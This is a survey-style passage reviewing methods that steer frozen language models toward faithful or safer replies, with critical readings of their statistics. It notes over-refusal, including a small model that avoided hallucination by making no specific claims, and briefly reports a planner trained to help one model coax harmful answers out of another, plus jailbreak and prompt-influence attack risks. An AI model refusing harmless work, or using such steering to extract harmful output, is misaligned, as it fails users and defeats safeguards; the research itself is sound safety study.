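*KCTS* (knowledge-constrained tree search; Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the generator unchanged. It uses Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, and trains a detector to recognise where a reply departs from its source. The detector adds 0.21% extra weights to the model's layers, and an operator can switch these added weights off.

Training this controller requires replies in which the first unsupported token is known. Marking these by hand is expensive, so the researchers created them in two ways. For half of the examples, they paired a human reply with an unrelated passage and labelled every token unsupported. For the other half, they cut a human reply at a random point and had a language model finish it using the wrong passage and a temperature above 1, which makes errors more likely. They labelled only the new ending unsupported.

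Suppose a passage says a bridge opened in 1932, and a training reply begins "The bridge opened in 1930". The first four words get the label 1, and "1930" and everything after it get 0. FUDGE-style training would also label "The bridge opened in" 0, because the complete reply contains an error. Choi and colleagues argue that this trains a classifier to give harmless words low scores. Their detector therefore estimates only whether the text so far is already unfaithful to the source, which is narrower than what a value function estimates.

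The search does the looking ahead. For each token of the reply, the program repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the reply so far, it follows the highest-scoring branch of possible continuations to its end.
2. The base model proposes its likeliest next tokens at that point.
3. The detector estimates the probability that the text up to there is supported.
4. The program adds this estimate to the averages of all the tokens along the branch.

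After a fixed number of rounds, the program writes the token that it visited most often and begins again from there. In the first step, the score of a token is

V + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where V is the average estimate for the token, P its probability under the base model, n the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to the point where it branches off, and c a constant.

Suppose the base model gives "1930" a probability of 0.7 and "1932" a probability of 0.3 after "The bridge opened in", while the detector's estimates are 0.2 and 0.9. With c at 1 and one visit to each, "1930" scores 0.69 and "1932" scores 1.11, so the program explores "1932". If the averages stay the same, after five visits to "1932" its score falls to 1.02 and the score for "1930" rises to 1.06. The program then tries "1930" once more, in case a continuation improves its average. Over many rounds, most of the visits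 go to "1932", and the program writes it.

The researchers tested the method on Wizard of Wikipedia conversations about new topics and gave the model the right passage. UniEval, the rating model that also scored the policy adapters, automatically rated how well replies were grounded in the passage and how natural they sounded. The copying score measures how closely the reply matches the passage letter by letter. All three scores run from 0 to 100, and the human ratings use a three-point scale.

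| Flan-T5-XL with | Groundedness | Copying | Naturalness | Groundedness (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 75.7 | 37.1 | 71.7 | 1.95 |
| FUDGE | 83.5 | 54.0 | 73.7 | 2.19 |
| the new detector, no search | 87.9 | 56.6 | 70.3 | – |
| the new detector and search | 91.8 | 51.9 | 62.3 | 2.37 |
| fine-tuning instead of steering | 95.2 | 37.8 | 76.4 | – |

Both the detector and the search contributed to the improvement, and the raters' scores ranked the methods in the same order as UniEval's. The raters also found the replies more relevant than the unsteered model's (2.55 against 2.30). ChatGPT, a much larger model, did better still, with 2.62 for groundedness. The size of the improvement is uncertain because two of the three raters were co-authors and only 100 examples were scored.

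As with the policy adapter, part of the gain comes from copying. Raters judged 17% of the steered replies to be unnatural copies of the passage, compared with 12% of the unsteered ones. But even without the copies, groundedness rose from 1.81 to 2.24. The fall in the UniEval naturalness score looks less worrying because ChatGPT scored even lower (57.6) and human raters found the steered replies more fluent than the unsteered ones.

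Fine-tuning the same model on the dataset produced a higher groundedness score than the frozen model achieved, with hardly any extra copying. Choi and colleagues list this result for reference only and argue that fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities.

The search is also slow. With 20 rounds per token, a 20-token reply takes 400 passes through the base model and 400 through the detector. Steering only the opening takes less computation. When the program searched for the first five tokens and let the base model write the rest, groundedness reached 85.9, achieving about 60% of the full improvement. Searching for the first 16 tokens gave 90.0.

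### Recent work, mostly outside dialogue

Keeping replies faithful to a source is harder in conversation. *mtRAG*, a benchmark with 110 human conversations about documents, found that even strong systems struggle in late turns. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a competition that builds on mtRAG, lists some causes: a system has to work out what "it" refers to, follow changes in what the user wants, recognise requests that the documents cannot answer, and avoid repeating unsupported statements from earlier turns. Most recent dialogue work trains the generator itself to handle these problems.

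The strongest recent controller for a frozen model handles single questions. It addresses the problem of misleading search results, which the older experiments avoided by supplying the right passage. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) had two large models check the ten passages retrieved for each of about 5,000 questions. Depending on the search system, between 20.3% and 35.0% of the passages were misleading. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the results, increased that share.

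Each passage can lead the model to a different answer, so the program needs a way to choose. A common rule keeps the answer with the lowest entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the next tokens. The entropy is 0.69 for two tokens at 50% each and 0.06 for a split of 99% to 1%. Low entropy means the model is confident, but misleading passages often make it confident too. The rule picked a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, slightly more often than random choice would (28.9%).

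Hsu and colleagues insert one short, fixed piece of text between the passage and the question. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model writes candidate texts, and GRPO trains it to write better ones. For each training question, they subtract the frozen model's average entropy on supporting passages from its average on misleading ones. The reward is how much the inserted text increases this difference, regardless of whether the answers are correct. In the paper's example, the entropies are 0.0013 on a misleading passage and 0.0021 on a supporting one, so the rule, which picks the answer with lower entropy, picks the wrong one. With the text inserted, they become 0.0121 and 0.0039, and the rule picks the right answer. The difference rises from −0.0008 to 0.0082, so the reward is 0.0090.

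After training, the program needs only the finished text. It runs the frozen Llama-3.1-8B once for each of the ten passages and keeps the answer with the lowest entropy. Word overlap with the correct answers averaged 0.477 when the model always read the top-ranked passage, 0.515 with the entropy rule alone and 0.534 with the trained text, so about two thirds of the gain required no training. The trained text lowered the share of answers that came from a misleading passage from 30.3% to 26.0%. The improvement carried over to four datasets not used in training. GPT-4o judged whether answers meant the same as the correct ones, and LODESTAR scored 0.64, the highest of the frozen-model methods judged this way.

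These scores measure correctness, so a model that faithfully repeats a misleading passage gets no credit. LODESTAR therefore improves the choice of source more than faithfulness to a given source.

*Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2025) describes KEDiT, the nearest design for dialogue. KEDiT compresses the retrieved passages into 16 vectors and feeds these into a frozen Llama-3-8B through small trained modules in the model's layers. Training uses no reinforcement learning. The compressor first learns to produce vectors from which the frozen model can reconstruct the passages, and then the modules learn to imitate the replies in the dialogue data.

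Graduate students rated KEDiT's replies on Wizard of Wikipedia at 3.36 out of 5 for informativeness and 4.09 for relevance. A fine-tuned Llama without access to the passages got 3.11 and 3.91. On conversations about medical research, KEDiT got 4.03 for informativeness and 4.72 for relevance, and the fine-tuned Llama got 3.83 and 4.50. But the raters did not score faithfulness, and comparing KEDiT with a model that had no source doesn't measure how closely KEDiT follows its own. Compressing several passages into 16 vectors might well lose exact names and doses.

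On familiar topics, KEDiT scored 22.5 for word overlap with the human replies, barely above the 22.0 of KnowledGPT, whose generator is about seventy times smaller. The two systems retrieve text differently, but such a small gain over five years suggests that word overlap is not very informative about current models.

A controller in *Lost with a Map* (2026) does work over several turns, though it checks against the conversation itself. The program turns a user's wishes into a search query, and language models tend to add conditions that nobody mentioned, such as free parking for someone who asked only for a cheap hotel. On 4,490 turns from conversations written by people, the controller reduced unsupported conditions from 1.16 to 0.53 per turn and missing ones from 1.25 to 0.97. It spoiled a correct query in about 1% of turns. The researchers left out turns about several subjects at once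 and didn't run the queries, so we don't know how the controller would affect the rest of a conversation.

Better evidence does not always lead to clearly better answers. In *The Fellowship of the Query*, Al-Maamari and Granitzer (2026) fine-tuned a small model to choose the next search step by imitating a stronger one. With the generator held fixed, the trained controller recorded more facts, but the improvement in final answers was not statistically clear.

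It's also unclear how well such controllers transfer to other generators. LODESTAR's inserted text sometimes helped another model more than the one it was trained with. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), which trains a critic to comment on a frozen generator's work, reports much weaker transfer. After reinforcement learning improved the generator, a critic trained with the old version raised the new version's success on a search task by only 2.0 percentage points, while a critic trained with the new version raised it by 13.9. General advice about doubtful passages may suit many models, but a critic that has learned one model's mistakes becomes less useful once the model stops making them.

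### When the source is wrong, missing or beside the point

Choi and colleagues warn that their search is likely to generate misinformation if the source passage contains it. Stronger steering can increase this risk by making the model less likely to correct the passage from memory. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) proposes a related check of whether a model steered towards its source also starts to use irrelevant text in the prompt.

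These controllers cannot recover the right text if retrieval misses it. The search in the KEDiT experiments found the wizard's sentence in only 80% of turns. In the other 20%, a selector cannot choose that sentence, and a detector can at most stop the model from inventing an answer. The results of Rashkin and colleagues and of Choi and colleagues don't reflect this problem, because both teams supplied the right passage every time.

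Even the right document may not answer the question directly. One user in the control-code experiments asked whether the boxer George Foreman had invented the grill named after him. The only relevant information in the passage was that Michael Boehm had created the concept. GPT-2 with control codes answered "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". To reply correctly, the model must infer that Foreman did not invent the grill, and rewarding overlap with the passage does not train it to make that inference.

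When the passage doesn't contain an answer, the reply should say so, but the control codes discourage this. "I don't know" contains a first-person pronoun, shares few or no words with the passage and doesn't follow from it, so it fails all three measures. FaithDial's rewritten replies include admissions of ignorance, which makes them better training data in this respect.

*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that steering the word probabilities reduces unfaithful text only on average, so it instead constrains what the model can write while extracting evidence. Even with this stricter guarantee of faithfulness, an exact extract can be as irrelevant to the question as a loose paraphrase, and it repeats any error in the document.

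A separate check before the reply is more promising. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) provides small add-ons for IBM's Granite 3.2 8B, one of which flags whether the retrieved passages can answer the user's last question. An operator could use the flag to decide whether the chatbot answers, searches again or says it doesn't know. The chatbot could also ask what the user meant, and *RAC* (2026) trains a model to ask such questions without adding details that aren't in the passages.

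Any of these checks can make a model too cautious. In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026), a small Llama model avoided hallucination by making no specific claims, even though it had source passages to use. To catch this, developers need to test a model on questions that can be answered from the source and questions that can't, and score the two sets separately.

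## Can a controller make replies safer by rewriting the prompt?

Some of the faithfulness controllers changed what the base model reads. A controller can try to make replies safer the same way, even if the provider withholds token probabilities. In the main experiment, on four small models with weak or no safety training, such a controller raised the average score for safety and quality from 0.305 to 0.818 on a scale of 0 to 1. However, almost all of the gain came from letting the model try again with a new prompt whenever a judge rejected its reply, and very little came from what the controller had learned about choosing prompts.

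### Hints for a closed model

In an earlier design, a small trained model writes a hint for each request, and the hint is added to the prompt of the language model that writes the reply. Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, used versions of T5 with 220 or 750 million parameters to write hints for closed OpenAI models such as ChatGPT. They tested dialogue on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which an assistant helps people with tasks such as finding a hotel. A hint might be "[hotel] [inform] choice type [request] area", meaning that ChatGPT should describe the available hotels and ask which area the user prefers.

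The hint writer, a small model, first learns to imitate hints taken from labels in the dataset. During the reinforcement learning that follows, it writes a hint, ChatGPT answers four times, and the reward is the answers' average BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences they share with the human reply. A KL penalty keeps the hint writer close to the version trained by imitation. This penalty applies only to the hints, so unlike the penalty for a policy adapter, it doesn't limit how far the base model's replies can drift.

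The table shows ChatGPT's results after training on 80 dialogues. The combined score is the average of the first two columns plus BLEU.

| ChatGPT with | Suitable item offered | All requested details given | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no hints | 71.8 | 44.1 | 10.5 | 68.4 |
| hints, imitation only | 76.6 | 66.5 | 11.2 | 82.8 |
| hints, imitation and reinforcement learning | 90.9 | 82.2 | 10.2 | 96.7 |

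Reinforcement learning contributed about half of the improvement. Training the imitating version on ten times as many dialogues didn't help, and it scored 80.5. Adding reinforcement learning to it brought the score to 99.6. Older models trained on all 8,438 dialogues scored between 85.0 and 110.4.

Although BLEU was the reward, reinforcement learning lowered BLEU on the test conversations in all eight of Li and colleagues' comparisons. The task scores, which were not part of the reward, rose. The controller therefore probably didn't just exploit its reward, but the cause of the improvement is unclear. Perhaps the hints began to ask for more details, which would help the user but make the reply less like the human one. The researchers didn't test whether hints can make replies safer.

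### Reply, score, rewrite, repeat

Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, apply reinforcement learning to safety prompts. Their controller doesn't write any text. It decides how much a separate "improvement model" gets to know about earlier attempts before that model rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the base model reads before the user's message. The process runs as follows:

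1. The base model replies to the user.
2. A judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, gives the reply a quality score q for coherence and relevance, and a safety score s for the absence of harmful content. Both run from 0 to 1.
3. If the scores reach 0.9, the program accepts the reply.
4. Otherwise, the program condenses the attempts so far into 36 numbers.
5. From these numbers, the controller picks one of 11 strategies for rewriting the system prompt.
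6. The base model tries again with the new prompt, until a reply passes or the attempts run out.

For example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the base model starts to explain. The judge rejects the reply, the controller rewrites the system prompt, and on a later attempt the model declines because bombs are dangerous.

The simplest strategy, Minimal, rewrites the prompt without any history. Raw History passes on every earlier prompt, reply and score. Other strategies pass on a summary written by a language model, or only the best, worst and latest attempts.

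The controller is a deep Q-network, a small neural network that estimates the future reward for each of the 11 strategies. It chooses strategies partly at random during training and afterwards always picks the one with the highest estimate. It works like the value functions described earlier but rates ways of rewriting a prompt instead of tokens.

The 36 numbers include recent scores, each strategy's track record, the number of attempts, the category of harm and an estimate of risk. Four form a fingerprint of the user's message, which helps the controller recognise similar messages. None represents the wording of the reply or of earlier turns. Several describe the training run, such as the share of harm categories completed, and have no obvious meaning in a deployed chatbot. Orme and colleagues tested the controller only on single messages and left longer conversations to future work, although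 they present it as sensitive to the dialogue.

### A steep reward

The reward multiplies powers of the two scores:

r = q^(0.6 × 10) × s^(0.4 × 10) = q⁶ × s⁴

The 0.6 sets how much quality counts relative to safety, and the 10 sets how steeply the reward falls as the scores drop. A reply with q = 0.9 and s = 0.6 gets 0.531 × 0.130, or about 0.07, though the paper prints 0.06. A gate then sets the reward to zero if any critical safety measure, such as the one for hate or violence, falls below a threshold. Orme and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.8, so a reply with an overall safety score of 0.6 would probably get a reward of zero.

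The gate is necessary because the formula gives quality more weight than safety. A reply with perfect quality and a safety score of 0.8 gets 0.41, while one with perfect safety and a quality score of 0.8 gets 0.26.

The researchers also use the formula, without the gate, to report their results, so we can't tell from the averages alone how many replies were unsafe. The formula is so steep that a reply scoring 0.9 on both measures gets only 0.35. A rise in the average from 0.305 to 0.818 could mean that every reply went from 0.89 to 0.98 on both measures, which few users would notice. It could also mean that the share of perfect replies rose from 30% to 82% and the rest were worthless.

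### How much comes from retrying?

Orme and colleagues tested the controller on 600 prompts, 50 from each of 12 categories of harm. The base models were two uncensored models with about 3 billion parameters, BlackSheep and Evil-Alpaca, and fine-tuned versions of DialoGPT-Large and a small DeepSeek-R1 model. They also ran each of the 11 strategies on its own, in the same loop and with the same judge. The table shows two of these strategies.

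| Method | BlackSheep | DialoGPT | DeepSeek-R1 | Evil-Alpaca | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 0.193 | 0.287 | 0.290 | 0.451 | 0.305 |
| Always Minimal | 0.867 | 0.589 | 0.777 | 0.932 | 0.791 |
| Always Raw History | 0.935 | 0.567 | 0.781 | 0.945 | 0.807 |
| Learned choice | 0.833 | 0.647 | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.818 |

The Minimal strategy achieved 95% of the total gain with no learned choice and no record of earlier attempts. Raw History, the best fixed strategy, achieved 98%. Learned selection added the remaining 0.011. The paper gives no margins of error, but if individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 0.010, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

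The controller looks better when compared with the average score of the eleven fixed strategies, which was 0.751. The researchers didn't compare it with a program that picks strategies at random, which would have shown how much the controller had learned. Such a program might also score about 0.751.

No fixed strategy works best on every model in their results, so they argue that the controller's advantage is consistency. But nine of the eleven fixed strategies beat the controller on BlackSheep, and seven beat it on Evil-Alpaca. An operator usually runs one model and can test all eleven strategies on it. Picking the best one for each model would have given an average of 0.837, higher than the controller's 0.818, although the first figure is slightly inflated because it relies on choosing strategies after seeing the results. The controller could still be useful to an operator who changes models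 often and can't repeat the tests.

It's also unclear how much the rewritten prompts contributed beyond the extra attempts. To separate the two effects, we'd need a baseline that keeps the original prompt and samples new replies until the judge accepts one. If a model wrote a perfect reply 30% of the time and a worthless one otherwise, five independent samples would include a perfect reply 83% of the time, which is close to the controller's result. Real resampling would do worse because some prompts produce an unsafe reply nearly every time.

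Methods without this loop did much worse. The best of eleven fixed safety prompts scored 0.471. OPRO, the best of five existing methods that search for good prompts, scored 0.342, and the other four scored lower than the models with no controller. Orme and colleagues conclude that such methods fail because they don't adapt to the interaction. But they don't say how many attempts these methods had at each reply, so the difference may again come largely from retrying.

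The controller has a clearer advantage in the number of rounds, needing about 3.7 on average while most fixed strategies needed between 4.5 and 5.2. In a small timing test, however, a reply took 89.3 seconds with the controller, 80.0 with Minimal and 129.4 with a strategy that adds summaries. Most of that time goes to the judge, which takes 20.4 seconds per call. The researchers report that in preliminary tests a small local judge cut the time per round to less than a second. That would make the method far more practical, but each round the controller avoids would then save less time.

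### One judge and one set of prompts

In the policy-adapter experiments, the same model supplied the reward and the main score. Here the judge also determines when to stop making attempts, so its mistakes affect the replies even after training. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe replies, and a base model gives only unsafe replies to a certain prompt. The chance that an unsafe reply gets a passing score rises from 5% with one attempt to 23% with five. Extra attempts can therefore raise the measured score without making the replies safer, and no human raters checked the results.

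Orme and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single judge. They argue that keeping the judge constant isolates the controller's effect, and that the comparison between methods is valid even if other judges would give different scores. This is a fair defence of the comparison between the controller and the fixed strategies, which all had the same chance to benefit from the judge's errors. It doesn't cover the main reported gain, which comes from the comparison with the plain model, because the plain model had only one attempt.

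The researchers chose the score's two exponents (0.6 and 10 in the final version) by trying 25 combinations on BlackSheep and keeping the one with the highest score. But the score depends on those exponents, and the researchers don't say whether they scored each combination with its own exponents or all of them with the same ones. If they used different exponents, identical replies would get different scores, so the results would not be comparable. Using the same exponents throughout would give an advantage to the controller trained on them.

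The tuning and test prompts also appear to be the same. The paper describes one fixed set of 600 prompts and no separate set for tuning, and the best combination in the tuning experiment scored 0.833, the same as BlackSheep in the main test. Two neighbouring combinations scored 0.822 and 0.803, so choosing the best may have inflated BlackSheep's result by a few hundredths. That is small compared with the total gain of 0.513 but larger than the lead of 0.011.

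Orme and colleagues don't say which prompts they trained the controller on. If these included the test prompts, the controller could have used the fingerprints to learn which strategy worked for each one. The researchers had more than a million prompts, so they could easily have kept some aside for testing. They list five million training steps, which would take more than three years at 20.4 seconds each. Presumably they ran many steps at once, reused stored scores or had a faster judge, but they don't explain this.

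### Nothing was unlearned

Orme and colleagues call their method "inference-time behavioural unlearning" and tested whether the improvement lasted after they removed the controller. This test used fewer prompts than the main test, so the scores with the controller differ between the two.

| Model | No controller | With controller | After removal | Replies scoring at least 0.8 after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
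| BlackSheep | 0.193 | 0.910 | 0.676 | 90.5% |
| Evil-Alpaca | 0.451 | 0.990 | 0.902 | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.290 | 0.793 | 0.671 | 72.1% |
| DialoGPT | 0.287 | 0.573 | 0.524 | 60.1% |

In this test, the program removed the rewritten system prompt but left the best reply in the conversation. It then sent the same question again, with a new instruction to follow the previous reply's approach and keep its tone and safety standards. The model could score well by repeating that reply.

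The base model's weights never changed, so it can't have unlearned anything. In a fresh conversation with its original prompt, it would give the same replies with the same probabilities as before, so its average score would return to where it started. The test does suggest that one good reply in the context helps a model give another, at least to the same question. The researchers concede only that the sample was limited.

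Two of the table's figures for BlackSheep also contradict each other. If 90.5% of its replies scored at least 0.8, the average would be at least 0.724, even if all the others scored zero, but the reported average is 0.676.

*CAP* (Wang and Guo, 2026) also uses the word "unlearning" for a method that leaves the weights unchanged. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a prompt generator that suppresses chosen knowledge in a language model. The paper says the knowledge returns when the operator withdraws the prompt, and presents this as an advantage.

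### Testing harmless requests and safer models

Orme and colleagues say it is unclear how their controller would work with well-aligned models, since they tested only four model families and concentrated on unsafe ones. A model with good safety training would refuse most openly harmful requests on its first attempt, so the controller would rarely be needed. Over-refusal would then be a bigger concern, but the researchers drew all their test prompts from categories of harm and didn't measure how often the steered models refused harmless requests.

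*Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative test of a different kind of controller. Its trained module adapts the system prompt to each user message by changing the vectors that represent the prompt rather than its words. The module is trained without reinforcement learning to make a stock refusal more likely after harmful requests and a helpful reply more likely after harmless ones. This training requires backpropagation through the frozen model's layers, so the method doesn't suit closed models.

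The researchers kept 30% of the prompts for testing and counted refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. In the table, the "before" results use an ordinary safety prompt and the "after" results use the trained module.

| Model | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10% | 90% | 3% | 20% |
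| Zephyr-7B | 33% | 93% | 7% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 83% | 100% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 90% | 70% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 97% | 30% | 3% |

With only 30 test prompts of each kind, one prompt changes a figure by about 3 points, but the largest differences are far greater. Phi and Zephyr refused few harmful requests without the module, and adding it made them much safer but somewhat too cautious. The two Llama models already refused every harmful request. The module mainly stopped them from refusing harmless ones, but it also led them to answer a few harmful ones. A test with only harmful prompts would have missed the improvement in the Llama models and shown only a slight loss of safety.

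At first, the module did not help against jailbreaks, which are requests disguised or reworded to get past a model's safety training. After Sharma and colleagues added examples of six kinds of attack to the training data, the four models for which they give figures refused between 48% and 79% of jailbreaks on average. The researchers also warn that letting the user's message influence the system prompt could create new ways to attack the model. The same risk seems to apply to SafeCtrl-RL, where the improvement model may read the user's message and the unsafe replies before it writes the new instructions.

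A controller can also choose a prompt before the base model writes anything, which avoids the wait for repeated attempts. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Frozen LLMs*, describe one that picks a system prompt from a fixed pool for each message and learns from the scores of the replies. An operator supplies a weight w between 0 and 1, and the controller tries to maximise

w × usefulness + (1 − w) × safety

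Suppose a permissive prompt gives replies that average 0.9 for usefulness and 0.5 for safety, and a strict one gives 0.6 and 0.95. If w, the weight on usefulness, is 0.8, perhaps for a creative-writing service, the permissive prompt scores 0.82 overall and the strict one 0.67. If w is 0.2, for a children's service, the strict prompt scores higher, at 0.88 to 0.58. The operator can change the weight at any time without retraining the controller.

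Learning from similar messages is risky here because a question about making a cake resembles one about making a bomb. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the controller share experience between two groups of messages only if the prompts seem to affect both the usefulness and the safety of replies in the same way for each group. They report a total reward 10.98% higher than that of the methods they compared it with. The gain can't come from retrying, because the base model writes only one reply to each message. However, the reward still consists of automatic scores.

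## Can a controller steer the model through its internal states?

A controller can steer a model through its internal states, at least in short tests. Sysformer steered a model through vectors in its prompt, while other controllers change the activations between the model's layers. On single prompts, one method of this second kind raised three models' resistance to disguised harmful requests from between 21% and 48% to more than 90%, with little loss of helpfulness. The controllers that researchers trained and tested over several turns were meant to improve restaurant searches and simulated social encounters rather than resistance to harmful requests.

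### A hidden intention for each turn

Researchers separated the choice of what to do from the choice of words before large language models existed. *Latent Intention Dialogue Models* (Wen, Miao and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that helps people find a restaurant in Cambridge, England. At each turn, the system combines the user's message, an estimate of what the user wants and the number of matching restaurants in a database. A small policy network uses this information to compute a probability for each of up to 100 numbered intentions, and the program picks one. Another network then writes a reply based on that intention.

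The researchers derived the intentions from a set of human conversations instead of defining them by hand. They grouped the replies by their content words, used the groups as labels for about 40% of the replies, and let the system infer an intention for the rest. The resulting intentions are only loosely interpretable. Intention 0 started out as the label for thanks and goodbyes, but in one conversation the system also used it to apologise for finding no Indonesian restaurants.

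Reinforcement learning then changed only the policy network, not the network that writes the replies. A reply earned 1 point if it made the conversation more successful than the original human reply did, lost 1 if it made it less successful, and earned up to half a point more for resembling the human wording. With 100 intentions, task success rose from 63.2% to 84.6%, while the BLEU score for wording barely changed (from 0.242 to 0.240).

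People who talked to the system rated it almost the same before and after reinforcement learning. In 200 conversations with each version, they reported success 92.0% of the time before and 93.0% after, and rated naturalness at 4.29 and 4.28 out of 5. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the automatic test, which replays recorded conversations. The recorded user's next line is the same whatever the system replies, so the test favours a policy that gives out as much information as possible early. In one example, the user asks about Indian food, and the trained system immediately gives a restaurant's address and phone number. A controller that plans over several turns therefore needs to be tested with a partner who reacts to what it does.

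### Two extra tokens per turn

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Action Tokens*, trained a controller with such a partner, although the partner was another language model. They steered a frozen Llama-2-7B-chat with a small network called a planner. Each turn has four steps:

1. The frozen model processes the conversation so far, and the planner takes the last token's activation in the last layer as a summary of it.
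2. The planner converts this summary into an action, which is a list of 64 numbers.
3. A fixed matrix expands the action into two vectors of the same size as the vectors that represent ordinary tokens.
4. The program puts these two prefix tokens in front of the conversation, and the frozen model writes its next message.

On the next turn, the planner computes two new tokens from the longer conversation.

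An untrained planner would produce random vectors and confuse the model. The researchers therefore began with "self-cloning", in which they trained the planner and the matrix until the steered model gave high probability to messages the unsteered model had written. This changes nothing for the user, but it gives reinforcement learning a sensible starting point. Self-cloning worked best with the tokens at the front, where the steered model scored 3.24 on the researchers' main test, the same as without steering. It scored 2.72 with the tokens at the end and 1.67 with them between the scene description and the conversation.

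For the reinforcement learning stage, Li and colleagues froze the matrix and collected 10,000 three-round conversations, adding random noise to the planner's actions. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the total reward that would follow an action. Its target is

Q(now, action) = r + γ × Q(next turn, next action)

where r is the immediate reward and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the model is negotiating over some furniture. A blunt demand earns 3 points now, but the critic expects only 2 from the next turn on, for a total of 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8. A friendly question earns 2 now and leaves an expected 4, for a total of 5.6, so the planner learns to ask the question. The policy adapters and value functions described earlier predict or optimise the reward for one reply, so they would have preferred the demand.

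The training algorithm, TD3+BC, moves the planner towards actions that the critic rates highly, while keeping it close to actions in the data. Training took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time spent collecting the conversations.

The planner controls only two tokens, which also limits how much the training can damage the model's language. In preliminary tests, the researchers found that using more tokens could make the language worse.

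The main test used Sotopia, a set of 450 simulated social situations such as negotiating, persuading and working together. GPT-4 scored each conversation on seven criteria, including whether the model achieved its goal, kept its secrets and maintained the relationship.

| Model | With Llama 2 as partner | With Llama 3 as partner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no steering | 3.24 ± 0.14 | 3.25 ± 0.14 |
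| Llama 2, self-cloning only | 3.24 ± 0.15 | 3.29 ± 0.14 |
| Llama 2, reinforcement learning | 3.59 ± 0.13 | 3.73 ± 0.14 |
| GPT-4, no steering | 3.53 ± 0.14 | 3.65 ± 0.12 |

The paper says that the steered model surpasses GPT-4, but the two models' intervals overlap almost completely. The steered model's interval doesn't overlap with the unsteered Llama 2's, but these are 68% intervals, about half as wide as the usual 95% ones. With Llama 2 as the partner, the gain of 0.35 is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With Llama 3, which the planner wasn't trained with, the gain of 0.48 is about 2.4 standard errors. The planner probably helps, and there is reasonable evidence that the steered model matches GPT-4 in this test.

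The test provides little evidence about safety because none of the seven qualities is harmlessness, though one is obeying social rules. The conversations lasted three rounds, and no person took part in them or scored them. GPT-3.5 supplied the reward during training, and the final judge came from the same model family, so the planner may have learned what earns high scores from those models. The researchers say that conclusions about conversations with people would need further testing.

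A planner learns to do whatever is rewarded, so an attacker could use one too. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a planner to steer one model as it tried to draw harmful answers out of another over several turns. The steered model succeeded more often than the same model without steering. They suggest that a planner could also strengthen a model's defences, but left that to future work.

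### Amplifying one feature at a time

Humans can't interpret the 64 numbers in a planner's action. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) instead trained a controller whose actions each have a description in words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature has its own direction in the model's activations. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, using labels such as "mathematical notation" or "legal contracts".

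Before each new token, a small policy network reads the activation at one layer and picks one of about 16,000 features. The program adds that feature's direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activation:

steered activation = activation + c × feature direction

The researchers trained the policy with PPO, using a reward of 1 or 0 for the finished reply. To keep the policy from settling on a few features too early, they initially let it choose only from a small set, such as frequently active features. Any other feature becomes available once it has been active in the current reply. The finished system logs which feature it amplified at each token.

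To measure safety, Cho and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, harmful requests from HarmBench and counted its refusals. They also tested two ways of choosing features without training. BBQ tests social bias, and the figures below are for its ambiguous questions. All scores are percentages.

| Gemma 2 2B with | HarmBench | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | 41.46 | 60.17 |
| a random feature | 45.35 | 58.36 |
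| the most active feature | 48.03 | 59.94 |
| the learned choice of feature | 49.12 | 65.86 |

On HarmBench, amplifying whichever feature was already most active achieved 86% of the trained controller's gain without any learning, and amplifying random features achieved half of it. The controller's gain of 7.66 points is smaller than the 9.05-point standard deviation of the unsteered score over three runs. That much variation is odd, because the researchers always took the most likely token. The experiment therefore doesn't show that learning which feature to amplify makes this model safer. The bias test is better evidence for learning, because neither untrained method helped there.

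A controller that causes more refusals could also make the model refuse more harmless requests, a problem that XSTest was designed to measure. The XSTest score rose from 86.35% to 87.62%, but this may not mean that the model answered more harmless requests. Cho and colleagues list XSTest as a test of over-refusal, yet they describe its reward as a point for refusing a harmful request. They also trained a separate policy for each test, at layer 21 for HarmBench and layer 12 for XSTest, so we can't tell from these results how the HarmBench policy treats harmless requests, which an operator would need to know.

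Factual accuracy improved even less. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the score went from 3.78% to 4.00%, with a standard deviation of 0.29 points after steering. The model answers these questions from memory, so the test doesn't measure faithfulness to a source.

Results for Llama 3.1 8B were mixed. Refusals on HarmBench rose from 0.71% to 6.07%, a low rate that suggests this version of the model had little safety training. The XSTest score fell from 61.27% to 59.37%. A controller that acts on many layers at once can produce much larger changes, and it brought Gemma's HarmBench score to 87.14%. The researchers kept the single-layer version as their main method because its effects are easier to trace to one feature.

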